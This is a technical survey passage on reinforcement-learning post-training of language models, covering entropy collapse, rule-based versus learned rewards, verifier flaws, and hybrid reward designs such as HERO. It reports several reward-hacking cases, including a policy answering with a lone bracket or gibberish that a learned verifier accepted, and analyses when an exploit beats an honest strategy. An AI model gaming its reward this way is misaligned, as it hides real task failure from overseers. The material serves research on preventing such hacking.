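
Not every agent goes through cycles. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) describes five versions of a Qwen3-4B agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns. The first version had no entropy control, and its entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 nats over 250 steps. Learning then stalled, as it does in single-turn models whose entropy collapses.

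The attempts to prevent the collapse caused some of the instability that other researchers attribute to agents. A large entropy bonus in the second version turned the agent's output into noise. With a smaller bonus in the third, entropy still exploded, but more slowly and after a temporary peak in accuracy. Raising the upper clip limit only delayed the collapse. The fifth version used Clip-Cov with no bonus, and entropy oscillated less and less, settling from about 0.73 towards 0.64 by step 750. Verma also gave this version a different reward, so the improvement may not be due to Clip-Cov alone.

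The accuracy figures from that run show that such comparisons can easily mislead. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the fifth version's best score was 66.7%, but that evaluation used only about 36 questions. On 500 questions, it scored 44.0% in one evaluation and 55.6% in another. Verma no longer relies on the 66.7% figure and recommends using at least 500 questions for any comparison.

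Verma calls entropy the most useful diagnostic in reinforcement learning, but also describes a warning sign in the agent's behaviour: in a later series of runs, the number of turns per attempt spiked about 15 steps before the reward fell, as the agent lost its strategy and began to act erratically. Policy entropy can easily miss such a change because it is averaged over tokens. If an agent writes 200 tokens of reasoning and then a five-token command, the command accounts for only 2.4% of the tokens averaged. Policy entropy could therefore look healthy if the agent varied the wording of its reasoning but always ran the same search.

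A coding agent in the same book, built on Qwen3-14B, shows even more clearly that training can be stable without the agent learning. In the first version, which rewarded the agent only for passing the tests, entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 nats in about 30 steps and outputs shrank to around four tokens. Adding Clip-Cov and a KL penalty stopped the immediate collapse. After several more changes, the sixth version remained stable up to step 146 but did not learn to fix more bugs. Verma concludes that the tasks were too hard for a model of that size, so its varied attempts included too few successes to learn from.

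## The case for rewarding only what a rule can check

Entropy control affects how varied a policy's attempts are, but the reward determines which of them training reinforces. Some developers want that reward to come only from rules. A fixed checker applies the same standard throughout training, and anyone can read its code to see what it accepts. Before training Skywork-OR1, He and colleagues inspected the parsers of several mathematics verifiers by hand and dropped two of them. Nobody can inspect a reward model this way, and Pan and colleagues point out that its scores become less reliable as training changes the policy.

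### DeepSeek-R1: rules first, preferences last

The best-known case is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek that later appeared in *Nature*. DeepSeek trained the first of the paper's two models, R1-Zero, with GRPO from a 671-billion-parameter base model. The reward was the sum of an accuracy score and a format score, weighted equally.

For mathematics, a program compared the final answer with a reference answer and gave 1 or 0. For code, it ran tests, and for science questions, it checked which option the model had chosen. The format score depended on whether the reasoning was inside the required tags, but no rule judged the content of the reasoning. Over 10,400 training steps, with 16 attempts per question, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

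DeepSeek gives two reasons for leaving out neural reward models. It had seen policies hack them during large-scale training, and retraining them, the obvious remedy for hacking, takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process.

Rule-based checks can be slow, however. DeepSeek's checkers needed no GPU memory but took so long that the company ran them in parallel with sampling. It did little reinforcement learning on software engineering, where evaluation takes especially long.

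R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was weak at writing. For the second model, R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable examples. The first reinforcement-learning stage then kept the rule-based rewards and added one for the share of words in the target language. In a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the added reward kept the language consistent but slightly lowered coding performance.

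No simple rule could measure helpfulness, so the second stage added two reward models. One learned from 66,000 pairs of answers that another DeepSeek model had compared, and the other from 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek writes the total reward as a sum, but the type of prompt determined which parts applied. Rules still scored mathematics and code, while the reward models scored only general requests. The preference rewards applied only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps. DeepSeek says that using them for more steps may lead to reward hacking.

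DeepSeek's evidence that the policy exploited the helpfulness reward model is a training curve on which the helpfulness reward rises while performance on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, falls. This shows that training for helpfulness can damage another skill. To show exploitation, DeepSeek would also need evidence that people found the later answers less helpful.

The second stage as a whole raised R1's scores on two tests of general answers, from 62.1% to 87.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 75.6% to 92.3% on ArenaHard. AIME accuracy rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. Language models judge both general tests, and DeepSeek had used ArenaHard's prompt format to collect preferences for its reward model, so some of the gain may reflect agreement between similar judges. But R1 also tied for first in January 2025 in the style-adjusted ranking on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between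 models' answers. DeepSeek's practice therefore supports using rules wherever they exist and learned rewards briefly elsewhere, which is a weaker position than rewarding only what a rule can check.

### Why longer training on a learned reward can hurt

Older work supports stopping early. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy keeps optimising a learned reward. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the "gold" score instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its preferences, then used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each of these proxies.

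The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted numbers. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gold score is $\beta d^*$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when the divergence is 7.4 nats. If training continues to about 55 nats, the formula predicts that the whole gain disappears. With $\beta = 0.4$, the peak rises to 1.79 and comes later, at 20 nats. Larger reward models had this effect in the experiments: $\alpha$ stayed roughly constant and $\beta$ changed smoothly with size.

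Random errors in the proxy would not normally produce such a fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, expected true quality still rises with the proxy, but more slowly. The fall therefore suggests that the proxy has systematic errors and that training can move the policy towards them.

A KL penalty did not help the policy reach a better gold score at a given divergence from the initial policy. It worked like early stopping, as does DeepSeek's 400-step limit. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller one, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This counts against the idea that more capable policies exploit a reward model more, but the comparison covered only two policy sizes.

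Removing the separate reward model might not solve the problem. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that researchers have found the same rise and fall in methods that train the policy directly on preferences. Advocates of rules would replace the preferences themselves with a check against a known answer or a specification.

### A verifier that accepted a single bracket

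A learned verifier can also use a known answer. It only has to decide whether the policy's answer matches the reference, which should be much easier than judging helpfulness. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, first circulated as *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, tested whether such verifiers withstand training. (This is a different group from the Huang and colleagues who proposed trust region entropy.)

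Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. A rule checked each answer first, and a learned verifier then rechecked the answers the rule had rejected. To build the verifier, they fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on about 20,000 examples whose verdicts agreed with those of GPT-4o, a much larger model. Fine-tuning made the verifier better at classifying ordinary answers.

After about 450 training steps on DeepScaleR, a set of mathematics problems, the training reward rose sharply, but GPT-4o's scores for the answers later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening curly bracket, or with long strings of gibberish, and the verifier accepted both. The reward and GPT-4o's scores also diverged on two other training sets. The table shows the percentage accuracy of each run's best checkpoint.

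| Training problems | Test | Before training | Rule only | Rule and trained verifier | Divergence began |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | six mathematics benchmarks | 41.0 | 55.0 | 55.6 | about step 450 |
| Skywork-OR1 | six mathematics benchmarks | 41.0 | 58.7 | 55.5 | step 400 |
| WebInstruct-Verified | GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 36.4 | 41.4 | 35.9 | about step 200 |

The DeepScaleR run eventually collapsed, so choosing the best checkpoint hides much of the damage. Even with that choice, the science model was slightly worse than before training.

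The policy did not exploit two other learned verifiers, the same 1.5-billion-parameter model without fine-tuning and a 3-billion-parameter model that gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning. But when Huang and colleagues tested the 1.5-billion-parameter model directly, answers made of empty symbols fooled it 23.6% of the time. They suspect that their policy was too weak to discover the flaw. If so, a stronger policy may exploit a learned verifier that held up in an earlier training run, and the verifier's accuracy on ordinary answers does little to predict this.

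### Correct answers that rules reject

The rule-based verifiers in this study made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form, although over 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. One rejected 45° because the key gave the angle as π/4. A correct formula was also rejected because it was written out, while the key used combinatorial notation.

Huang and colleagues say that rules recognised only 86% of correct answers on average. That figure matches the average for the simplest of their three verifiers, which mostly compares strings; the other two averaged 92% and 93%. All three did much worse on general science questions, recognising between 35% and 58% of correct answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports from its own training comparisons that a strong learned verifier matters much more when answers are hard to check.

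GRPO penalises a correct answer that the verifier rejects. Suppose two of four attempts are correct. With a perfect verifier, the correct attempts each get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones get −1. If the verifier rejects one correct attempt because it gives the angle in degrees, that attempt gets −0.58, the same as the two wrong ones, and the other correct attempt gets +1.73. Training then favours the expected notation as well as correct mathematics.

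Rejecting correct answers also creates more groups in which every attempt gets the same reward. If the policy solves a problem 10% of the time, all eight attempts in a group fail 43% of the time. If the verifier recognises only 47% of correct answers, as one did on the science questions, the share of groups with no reward rises to 68%. This assumes the verifier's misses are random, but they probably cluster on problems whose reference answers have an unusual form, so the policy may never earn a reward on some problems it can solve.

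Wrongly rejecting an answer is usually less dangerous than wrongly accepting one. A missing reward slows learning or skews it towards certain formats, but it doesn't lead the policy towards gibberish. Training with the verifier that recognised 47% of correct science answers still raised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond by five points. This is the best argument for rules, but it holds only if they almost never accept a wrong answer. Software tests are less reliable in this respect, and agents do exploit them.

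### A coding agent trained on tests alone

For software agents, the usual rule is a set of tests. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), for example, describes a training stage in which the reward depends on whether the agent's code compiles and passes unit tests. In *CodeMidas*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in detail how to make such tests reliable. They trained Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 with GRPO on 5,545 tasks, using a pass-or-fail reward and no reward model.

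A construction agent creates each task by removing a working feature from an open-source project. The agent in training receives a description of the missing behaviour and must rebuild the feature. Hidden tests check what a command-line tool outputs, what a function returns, or how the program's state changes over a series of calls. They enforce only what the description specifies. If the description requires a certain type of error, for instance, the tests check the type but not the wording of the message.

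Ye and colleagues screened the tests before training. The tests had to fail twice on the incomplete project and pass four times with the original code restored. One agent searched the project for leftover copies of the deleted code. Another reviewed four attempts at each task, and the researchers discarded tasks whose tests accepted a wrong solution or rejected a correct one.

Training raised the pass rate on DeepSWE, which tests software repair, from 10.0% to 21.7%, and on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, from 63.7% to 72.2%. The starting model was already capable, so these results show what rule-based rewards can add in one stage of training, but not that they can produce such an agent alone. Training on 3,000 screened tasks gave better results than training on about 8,000 unscreened ones. But the screening removed tasks that were too easy or too hard as well as those with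 faulty tests, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of reliable tests.

The reward was purely rule-based, but language models had written and reviewed the rules. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar process, in which one model looks for tests that reject reasonable solutions and another for tests that are too weak. Using learned judgement before training helps because the policy cannot influence the reviewers, although it can still exploit any mistake they miss. Reliable rules for agents also take far more work to build than a check against an answer key.

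Hard tasks remain a problem. Ye and colleagues kept only tasks on which a strong screening model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. This reduces the number of uniform groups, but it also discards the hardest tasks, including those an agent might have learned most from. They also sampled 32 attempts per task, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* used 64. At a 5% success rate, 66% of groups are uniform with eight attempts, 19% with 32 and 4% with 64, but the larger groups require four and eight times as much sampling. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) instead adds a small reward based on the policy's own comparison of its attempts, so the reward no longer depends only on a rule.

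More attempts cannot help when no program can check whether the goal has been met. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training because their correctness was too hard to determine. For tasks without a reliable reward, such as writing, it relied on human-annotated examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. Even in programming, tests measure only part of what people want. Ye and colleagues deliberately used tests that ignore how a program works internally, so clear and convoluted programs earn the same reward if they behave alike. An agent trained this way has no direct incentive to write code that programmers can maintain.

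## The case for combining rule-based and learned rewards

Rule-based rewards cannot reward qualities that a program cannot check, and they usually give the policy nothing to learn from when every attempt in a group fails. A learned reward could solve both problems, but the policy may exploit it. Supporters of hybrid rewards think a rule can contain that risk if developers combine the two scores well. The four designs below differ mainly in when the learned score can affect the ranking of attempts. In the formulas, $v_i$ is the verifier's result for attempt $i$ (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure) and $m_i$ is the learned score.

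### Choosing the scorer by task

The most cautious design never mixes the two scores:

$$R_i = \begin{cases} v_i & \text{if the task has a checkable answer} \\ m_i & \text{if it is open-ended} \end{cases}$$

DeepSeek-R1's second training stage worked roughly this way. *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (Gulhane and Indurthi, 2025) uses the same rule in HARMO, a method for models that read images as well as text. HARMO also adds a format reward and a penalty for wrong answers that are too short. All attempts in a GRPO group answer the same prompt, so training never compares a checker's score of 1 with a reward model's score of 3.7.

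One study trained the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct on 21,192 questions about images, 76% of which could be checked by rules, and averaged the results over three training runs. Average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was 39.3% before training, 42.3% when a reward model scored every question, and 45.1% when rules scored the checkable questions and the reward model scored the rest. The hybrid's advantage may be slightly too high, because its 45.1% result seems to have included a format reward. Without that reward, the hybrid scored 44.4%.

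The comparison supports using a checker where one exists, but it has no run with rules alone, so it doesn't show that the learned reward added anything. The closest evidence is that mathematics accuracy fell to 43.8% when the 7-billion-parameter reward model was replaced with a 22-million-parameter model that only measured how similar a response was to a reference answer. The quality of the learned scorer therefore seems to matter a little.

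Choosing by task does nothing about failed groups or wrongly rejected answers on checkable tasks.

### Adding the scores

A weighted sum lets both kinds of score judge the same attempt:

$$R_i = \lambda\, m_i + \sum_k w_k\, v_{k,i}$$

Here $v_{k,i}$ is the result of check $k$, $w_k$ is its weight, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the learned score, not the entropy coefficient. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) sets all the weights to 1. A language model reads the instruction and chooses which checks to run. One check finds factual differences between two responses and gathers evidence on them. Another extracts requirements such as a length limit and writes a short Python program to test each one. Because language models write the programs and judge the facts, these checks are less dependable than a fixed answer checker.

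They tested the scores by using them to pick the better of two responses. The reward model alone averaged 56.5% accuracy, and adding the checks raised this to 72.5%. The improvement came from running the checks, not just from adding a second opinion. When a language model scored the responses directly instead, accuracy on their instruction-following benchmark fell from 75.5% to 58.8%.

Peng and colleagues also used the scores for training, but not for online reinforcement learning, which they considered too expensive. They sampled eight responses to each of 20,000 instructions and trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prefer the highest-scoring response over the lowest. The model reached 58.2% accuracy on an instruction-following test and 55.3% on TriviaQA, compared with 52.7% and 51.6% when the scores came from the reward model alone. Because the responses were a fixed set, the policy could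 not discover a mistake in the scorer and exploit it over hundreds of steps, so the results provide little evidence about reward hacking.

The main danger of adding rule-based and learned rewards together in online training is that a high score on one can make up for a low score on the other. A party invitation without an address can outscore a complete one if the judge model scores its tone highly enough. The developer has to choose weights that prevent this, and those weights depend on how widely the learned scores vary, which may change as the policy changes.

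*BoT-GRPO* (2026) applies the sum to individual tokens in training a model to write web-page components:

$$r_t = w_g\, G + w_s\, S_t$$

$G$ scores the whole response, and $S_t$ scores what happens at token $t$. The scores come from a program that inspects the code without running it and from several judge models. One judge receives only the user's request and an image of the finished page, so misleading comments in the code cannot affect its score.

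### Granting the learned score only after a pass

A gate removes the trade-off between the scores by ignoring the learned score of any attempt that fails. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior-GRPO*, use this reward for programming problems:

$$R_i = f_i + v_i + v_i\, m_i$$

The format score $f_i$ is 0 or 1, and $v_i$ is 1 only if the program passes every test. The learned score $m_i$ is a rating from 0 to 1 of the reasoning that the model wrote before its code. A correct, well-formatted solution earns between 2 and 3, while a wrong one earns at most 1, whatever its $m_i$.

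Fan and colleagues had a larger language model write reasoning for programming problems, then produce an improved version and a deliberately worse one. They trained the reward model to rank these versions. With the gated reward, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct averaged 57.4% on programming benchmarks, compared with 54.9% when the tests alone determined the reward. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average rose from 48.0% to 51.5%, but the gain on AIME was two more problems solved out of 30.

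They also compared the gate with a plain sum over the first 500 training steps. With the sum, the average reasoning score rose almost to its maximum within 50 steps while programming performance stagnated. With the gate, the reasoning score rose slowly and performance improved steadily. A softer gate, which multiplied the reasoning score by the share of tests passed, also did worse than the strict one. This is good evidence against rewarding the reasoning behind wrong programs, though it covers only one model and a short training period. Liu and colleagues similarly warn that reward models for individual reasoning steps are noisy and can lead to severe reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

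Among uniform groups, a gate helps only those in which every attempt passes, because the learned score can still favour the better-reasoned solutions. If every attempt fails, the gate discards the learned score and the attempts can be ranked only by format. Nearly all uniform groups on hard tasks are complete failures, so a gate offers little help there. On LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems, the gate raised accuracy from 58.5% to 68.3% on easy problems and left it at 9.7% on hard ones. However, results on the hard part of another benchmark, BigCodeBench, improved from 29.7% to 33.8%.

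### Ranking within the verifier's classes

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) introduces HERO, a method designed to learn from failed attempts as well as successful ones. HERO uses the learned score to rank attempts within each group, but never ranks a failure above a success.

Tao and colleagues first measured how well different scorers recognise correct answers. Three models each answered 250 mathematics problems, many chosen because their answers are hard to check. The table shows the results for the 750 answers, in per cent. A reward model gives a score instead of a verdict, so the researchers counted an answer as accepted if its score reached a threshold.

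| Scorer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple checker in verl | 10.1 | 0.3 | 53.6 |
| Math-Verify library | 38.6 | 1.6 | 67.6 |
| Math-Verify checker in verl | 68.4 | 0.0 | 83.7 |
| Trained 1.5-billion-parameter verifier | 49.5 | 6.3 | 70.9 |
| 7-billion-parameter reward model, threshold 1 | 91.7 | 46.4 | 73.2 |
| Same reward model, threshold 3 | 84.2 | 33.5 | 75.6 |
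| Same reward model, threshold 7 | 62.4 | 18.1 | 71.9 |

At the lowest threshold, the reward model accepts many correct answers that the checkers miss, but it also accepts nearly half of the wrong ones. At a threshold of 7, it still accepts 18% of the wrong answers, and it accepts fewer correct ones than the best checker. The reward model is therefore a poor substitute for the checkers.

The learned reward is better at ranking. Tao and colleagues took the attempts from one training step and used the verifier's results to label each one correct or wrong. For each group, they then estimated the chance that a correct attempt scored higher than a wrong one. The median was 92% and the mean 79%, but in 13.7% of the groups the ranking was close to chance.

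HERO converts the learned score into a position within the attempt's class:

$$u_i = \frac{m_i - \min m}{\max m - \min m + \epsilon}, \qquad \hat{R}_i = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha\, u_i & \text{if } v_i = 0 \\ (1-\beta) + 2\beta\, u_i & \text{if } v_i = 1 \end{cases}$$

The minimum and maximum cover only attempts from the same group with the same verifier result. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Failed attempts receive rewards between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, and successful ones between $1-\beta$ and $1+\beta$.

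Suppose four attempts have verifier results (1, 0, 0, 0) and model scores (2, 3, 1, −1), with $\alpha = \beta = 0.05$. The scores of the three failures run from −1 to 3, so their positions are 1, 0.5 and 0, and their rewards are 0.05, 0 and −0.05. The successful attempt is alone in its class, so the minimum score equals the maximum, its position is 0 and its reward is 0.95. Adding the verifier results to the model scores would instead give (3, 3, 1, −1), which ties the successful attempt with the first failure.

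HERO then multiplies all the rewards in a group by a shared weight:

$$w = w_{\min} + \frac{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}{1 + e^{-k(s - \bar{s})}}$$

In this formula, $s$ is the standard deviation of the learned scores in the group, $\bar{s}$ is its running average over training, and $k$ sets how quickly the weight changes. The weighting is meant to make the model learn more from prompts on which its attempts differ in quality. Tao and colleagues describe weights from 0.5 to 2 in the main text and from 0.4 to 3 in the appendix.

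### What HERO gained

Tao and colleagues trained two base models, Qwen3-4B-Base and the weaker OctoThinker-8B-Hybrid-Base, after first training each briefly on its own correct solutions. They used three sets of 2,000 mathematics problems. One set contained problems for which a generated solution had passed the checker, the "hard-to-verify" set contained problems for which it had failed, and the third was an even mixture. A solution can also fail because it is wrong, so the "hard-to-verify" set probably includes many problems that are just difficult.

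The next table shows average accuracy in per cent. Four of the tests have checkable answers. On the other two, GPT-4o or a similar judge compared each answer with a reference.

| Base model | Training problems | Tests | Reward model only | Rule only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | easy to check | checkable | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | easy to check | hard to check | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
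| Qwen3-4B | hard to check | checkable | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | hard to check | hard to check | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | mixed | checkable | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | mixed | hard to check | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |
| OctoThinker-8B | easy to check | checkable | 38.1 | 37.6 | 40.1 |
| OctoThinker-8B | easy to check | hard to check | 28.7 | 30.3 | 32.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B | hard to check | checkable | 35.4 | 34.6 | 41.0 |
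| OctoThinker-8B | hard to check | hard to check | 30.9 | 27.8 | 34.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B | mixed | checkable | 35.6 | 35.4 | 40.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | mixed | hard to check | 30.1 | 28.2 | 33.2 |

HERO had the highest average in every row, usually by two to five points. This consistency is the best evidence for it. One comparison looks unreliable because the Qwen3-4B results for reward-model-only training on hard-to-check and mixed data are identical to the decimal on all four checkable tests, which suggests a copying error.

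HERO's headline result of 66.3% on hard-to-check tests came from training on easy-to-check problems. When Qwen3-4B trained on hard-to-check problems instead, HERO reached only 56.5% on the same tests, slightly less than the rule-based reward alone achieved after training on easy-to-check problems. For this model, the choice of problems mattered as much as the choice of reward. OctoThinker, however, did best after training on the hard-to-check set, so these results don't support a general recommendation about which problems to use.

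Part of the gain might also be available without a ranking. Tao and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a verifier that answered only yes or no. On the hard-to-check tests, the policy trained with this verifier scored 62.5% after training on easily checked problems and 63.3% after mixed training, not far below HERO's 66.3% and 64.1%. On the checkable tests, however, it did no better than a policy trained with the rule-based reward when both used easily checked problems, and about two points better when both used the mixed set.

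Unless noted, the ablations all used Qwen3-4B and easily checked problems. Their "hard-to-verify" figure of 73.2% matches the score on one 250-problem test, not the two-test average of 66.3%. With one answer per problem, a 3.8-point difference on that test is nine or ten problems.

| Variant | Checkable tests | Hard-to-check test |
|---|---|---|
| Full HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |
| Without the group weight | 60.8 | 69.4 |
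| With a 72-billion-parameter reward model | 62.8 | 71.4 |
| Plain sum, rule weighted 0.1 | 57.6 | 60.2 |
| Plain sum, rule weighted 0.5 | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| Plain sum, rule weighted 0.9 | 55.9 | 60.4 |

None of the plain sums clearly improved on the rule alone, which scored 58.3% on the checkable tests and 61.0% on the hard-to-check test. HERO's lead over them is large enough to take seriously. Using the much larger reward model made no clear difference, and Tao and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from how HERO combines the scores. They also found that grading the failures mattered most. Grading only the failures, with the same reward for every success, raised accuracy from 59.4% to 61.4% on the checkable tests and from 62.2% to 68.4% on the hard-to-check test. Narrow reward ranges ($\alpha = 0.05$) worked best for checkable tasks, and wider ones (0.1 or 0.2) worked best for mixed tasks.

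### Does the learned score stay bounded?

Tao and colleagues present the narrow reward ranges as a safeguard because the learned score can move a reward by at most 0.05 in either direction. But training uses advantages rather than raw rewards, and standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards when computing them. Whether the learned score's effect on training stays small therefore depends on how much the rewards in the group vary.

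In the example with one success, the rewards (0.95, 0.05, 0, −0.05) have a standard deviation of about 0.413 and give advantages of 1.73, −0.45, −0.58 and −0.70. The rule alone would give 1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each of the three failures. As intended, the learned score slightly adjusts the penalties but cannot turn a failure into a success.

Now suppose that all four attempts fail and receive the rewards (0.05, 0, −0.05, 0). The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is only 0.035, so the advantages are

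$$(1.41,\ 0,\ -1.41,\ 0)$$

The failed answer that the reward model ranks highest is reinforced about 80% as strongly as the only correct answer in the other group. Reducing $\alpha$ to 0.0005 would leave these advantages almost unchanged. The learned score therefore has its full effect again when every answer in a group fails, which matters most on hard tasks. The table shows which score decides the ranking under each design when GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

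| Design | All attempts fail | Some pass | All attempts pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer by task, on a checkable task | no ranking | rule | no ranking |
| Weighted sum | learned score | both, depending on the weights | learned score |
| Gate | no ranking, apart from format | rule, then learned score among the successes | learned score |
| HERO | learned score | rule, then learned score within each class | learned score |

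The gate has the same problem when every attempt passes, because the correct solution with the lowest reasoning score gets a strongly negative advantage. This is less worrying because every solution that training reinforces in such a group has passed the tests.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation would cancel HERO's group weight, because the weight multiplies every reward in the group by the same number. Tao and colleagues say that they use GRPO in the verl library, but they give no formula for the advantage. They call the weighting "advantage reweighting", although their formula applies it to the reward. This description is compatible with three implementations. If the code follows that formula and the standard version of GRPO, the weight did nothing, and the gains of 1.2 and 3.8 points in the ablation must be chance. If the code multiplies the advantages after the division, the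 weight works but the bound still fails in uniform groups. If the code only subtracts the mean, both the weight and the bound work.

HARMO does leave out the division. Gulhane and Indurthi use

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j} R_j$$

because dividing by the standard deviation gives prompts different weights depending on how much their rewards vary. Under this formula, the best failure in the all-failed group would get an advantage of 0.05, compared with 0.71 for the successful attempt in the other example. The bound would then be real. But the lesson from failed groups would also be about fourteen times weaker than the lesson from that success, and learning from failed groups was one of the main reasons for using HERO. A developer has to choose how much to trust the learned score there, and $\alpha$ would at last control that choice. (Without the division, the scale of the scores also matters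 between prompts. In a method like HARMO, a reward model whose scores vary by several points would give open-ended tasks larger updates than mathematics.)

Giving the learned score more influence can help if it ranks failures well, since some may be correct answers that the checker rejected and others may be close to correct. But the same reward model was easy to exploit when Tao and colleagues trained with it alone. On hard-to-check problems, its average score rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps. Accuracy on MATH500, a subset of MATH, fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and then almost to zero. The far better reward-model-only results in the main table presumably come from checkpoints before such a collapse. HERO would be safer because groups with some successes keep pulling the policy towards correct answers, but this protection weakens as such groups become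 rarer.

### Combined rewards for agents

All the measured comparisons between these designs use single-response tasks, but agents seem to need combined rewards more, because their attempts are longer and success is often harder to check. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) argues that a sparse reward at the end limits training and makes it hard for agents to learn to correct errors along the way. Agent developers in 2026 have mostly used gates and routing instead of finely balanced mixtures of scores.

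*Agent World Model* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for agents that use software tools in artificially generated environments. At each step, a rule checks whether the tool call has the required format. A violation ends the attempt immediately with a reward of −1, which discourages malformed calls and avoids running the rest of a long attempt. If the attempt ends normally, a language-model judge assisted by code decides how well the agent did the task.

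This resembles the gate in Posterior-GRPO but offers much less protection. Fan and colleagues' rule checks that a program works, and the learned score is only used to rank working programs. In *Agent World Model*, the rule checks that the calls are well formed, but the judge decides whether the agent succeeded, so a well-formed attempt that misleads the judge can still earn a high reward.

The scoring method for a technical-support agent can depend on the type of action it takes. In *Adapting Technical-Service LLM Agents with Latent Logic Augmentation* (2026), the agent either calls a tool or writes a reply, and it gets no reward if it chooses the wrong one. A tool call must match the expected parameters exactly. For a reply, a small, fast model first scores how well the text agrees with the expected answer, and only ambiguous cases go to a judge model with 32 billion parameters.

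The cascade reduces the time spent computing rewards, and Liu and colleagues recommend this kind of arrangement when a system has to score many responses. However, two replies to the same customer may get their scores from different models. If one model tends to give higher scores, a method that compares attempts within a group will partly reward the agent for being scored by that model. Developers would need to calibrate the two models against each other.

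*AgentOmnia* (2026), a report on agents for a wide range of applications, avoids differences in scale by converting every score to 0 or 1. A program sends each attempt to a rule, to a judge with a written list of criteria, or to both, depending on the type of task. Binary scores are easy to compare and prevent a learned score from outweighing a rule just because its values are larger. But they discard the finer distinctions that make learned rewards useful in uniform groups.

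If a rule fails to run, the system passes the attempt to a language-model judge, so a broken checker does not turn good attempts into failures. However, an agent whose output reliably crashes the checker would then be scored by the judge, which may be easier to mislead than the strict rule. *AgentOmnia* warns against selecting a reward model for agents by accuracy or average error alone, because these measures can hide the failures that matter most once a policy starts optimising the score.

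## Whether entropy regularisation reduces reward hacking

The experiments on entropy regularisation described so far measured accuracy, which does not by itself show whether a policy games its reward. The entropy bonus could plausibly reduce reward hacking or make it worse. Suppose the household agent can earn its reward either by cleaning the spatula or by exploiting a flaw in the checking program. A policy with little randomness repeats whatever worked first. If the agent found the exploit first, more exploration might have led it to the intended solution before training settled. But if it started out cleaning spatulas, exploration could lead it to a flaw it would otherwise never have found.

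### The best policy under an entropy bonus

A formula describes where training with a bonus should end up. Assume that the environment is deterministic and that the bonus adds up the entropy over the whole attempt. The policy that maximises reward plus bonus then gives each trajectory the probability

$$\pi^*(\tau) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)/\lambda}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{R(\tau')/\lambda}}$$

If the exploit earns a reward of 1.0, the honest solution earns 0.8, and $\lambda$ is 0.1, their weights are $e^{10}$ and $e^{8}$. The exploit therefore gets 88% of the probability, compared with 100% without the entropy bonus.

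Now suppose the agent can carry out the honest strategy in 100 equally rewarded ways, such as searching the drawers in different orders, while the exploit works in only one. The agent then chooses the honest strategy 93% of the time. In general, having $N$ equally rewarded variants has the same effect as adding $\lambda \ln N$ to a strategy's reward. Here that is 0.46, which exceeds the exploit's 0.2 advantage in reward. If the exploit has the 100 variants instead, the agent chooses it 99.9% of the time.

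The bonus therefore favours strategies with many variants, whether or not they are exploits. Some exploits have a huge number of variants, such as the strings of gibberish that passed Huang and colleagues' learned verifier. If the verifier accepts any token, a 1,000-token response earns the maximum bonus calculated earlier, 11.9 at a coefficient of 0.001, while a sensible response of the same length earns about 0.2. Since the verifier's reward is only 1, the best policy under this objective would write gibberish.

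The formula shows that an entropy bonus does not inherently favour honest behaviour. It does not predict which strategy the policy finds first, and in practice training usually stops long before the policy reaches the optimum.

### A guarantee that covers small errors

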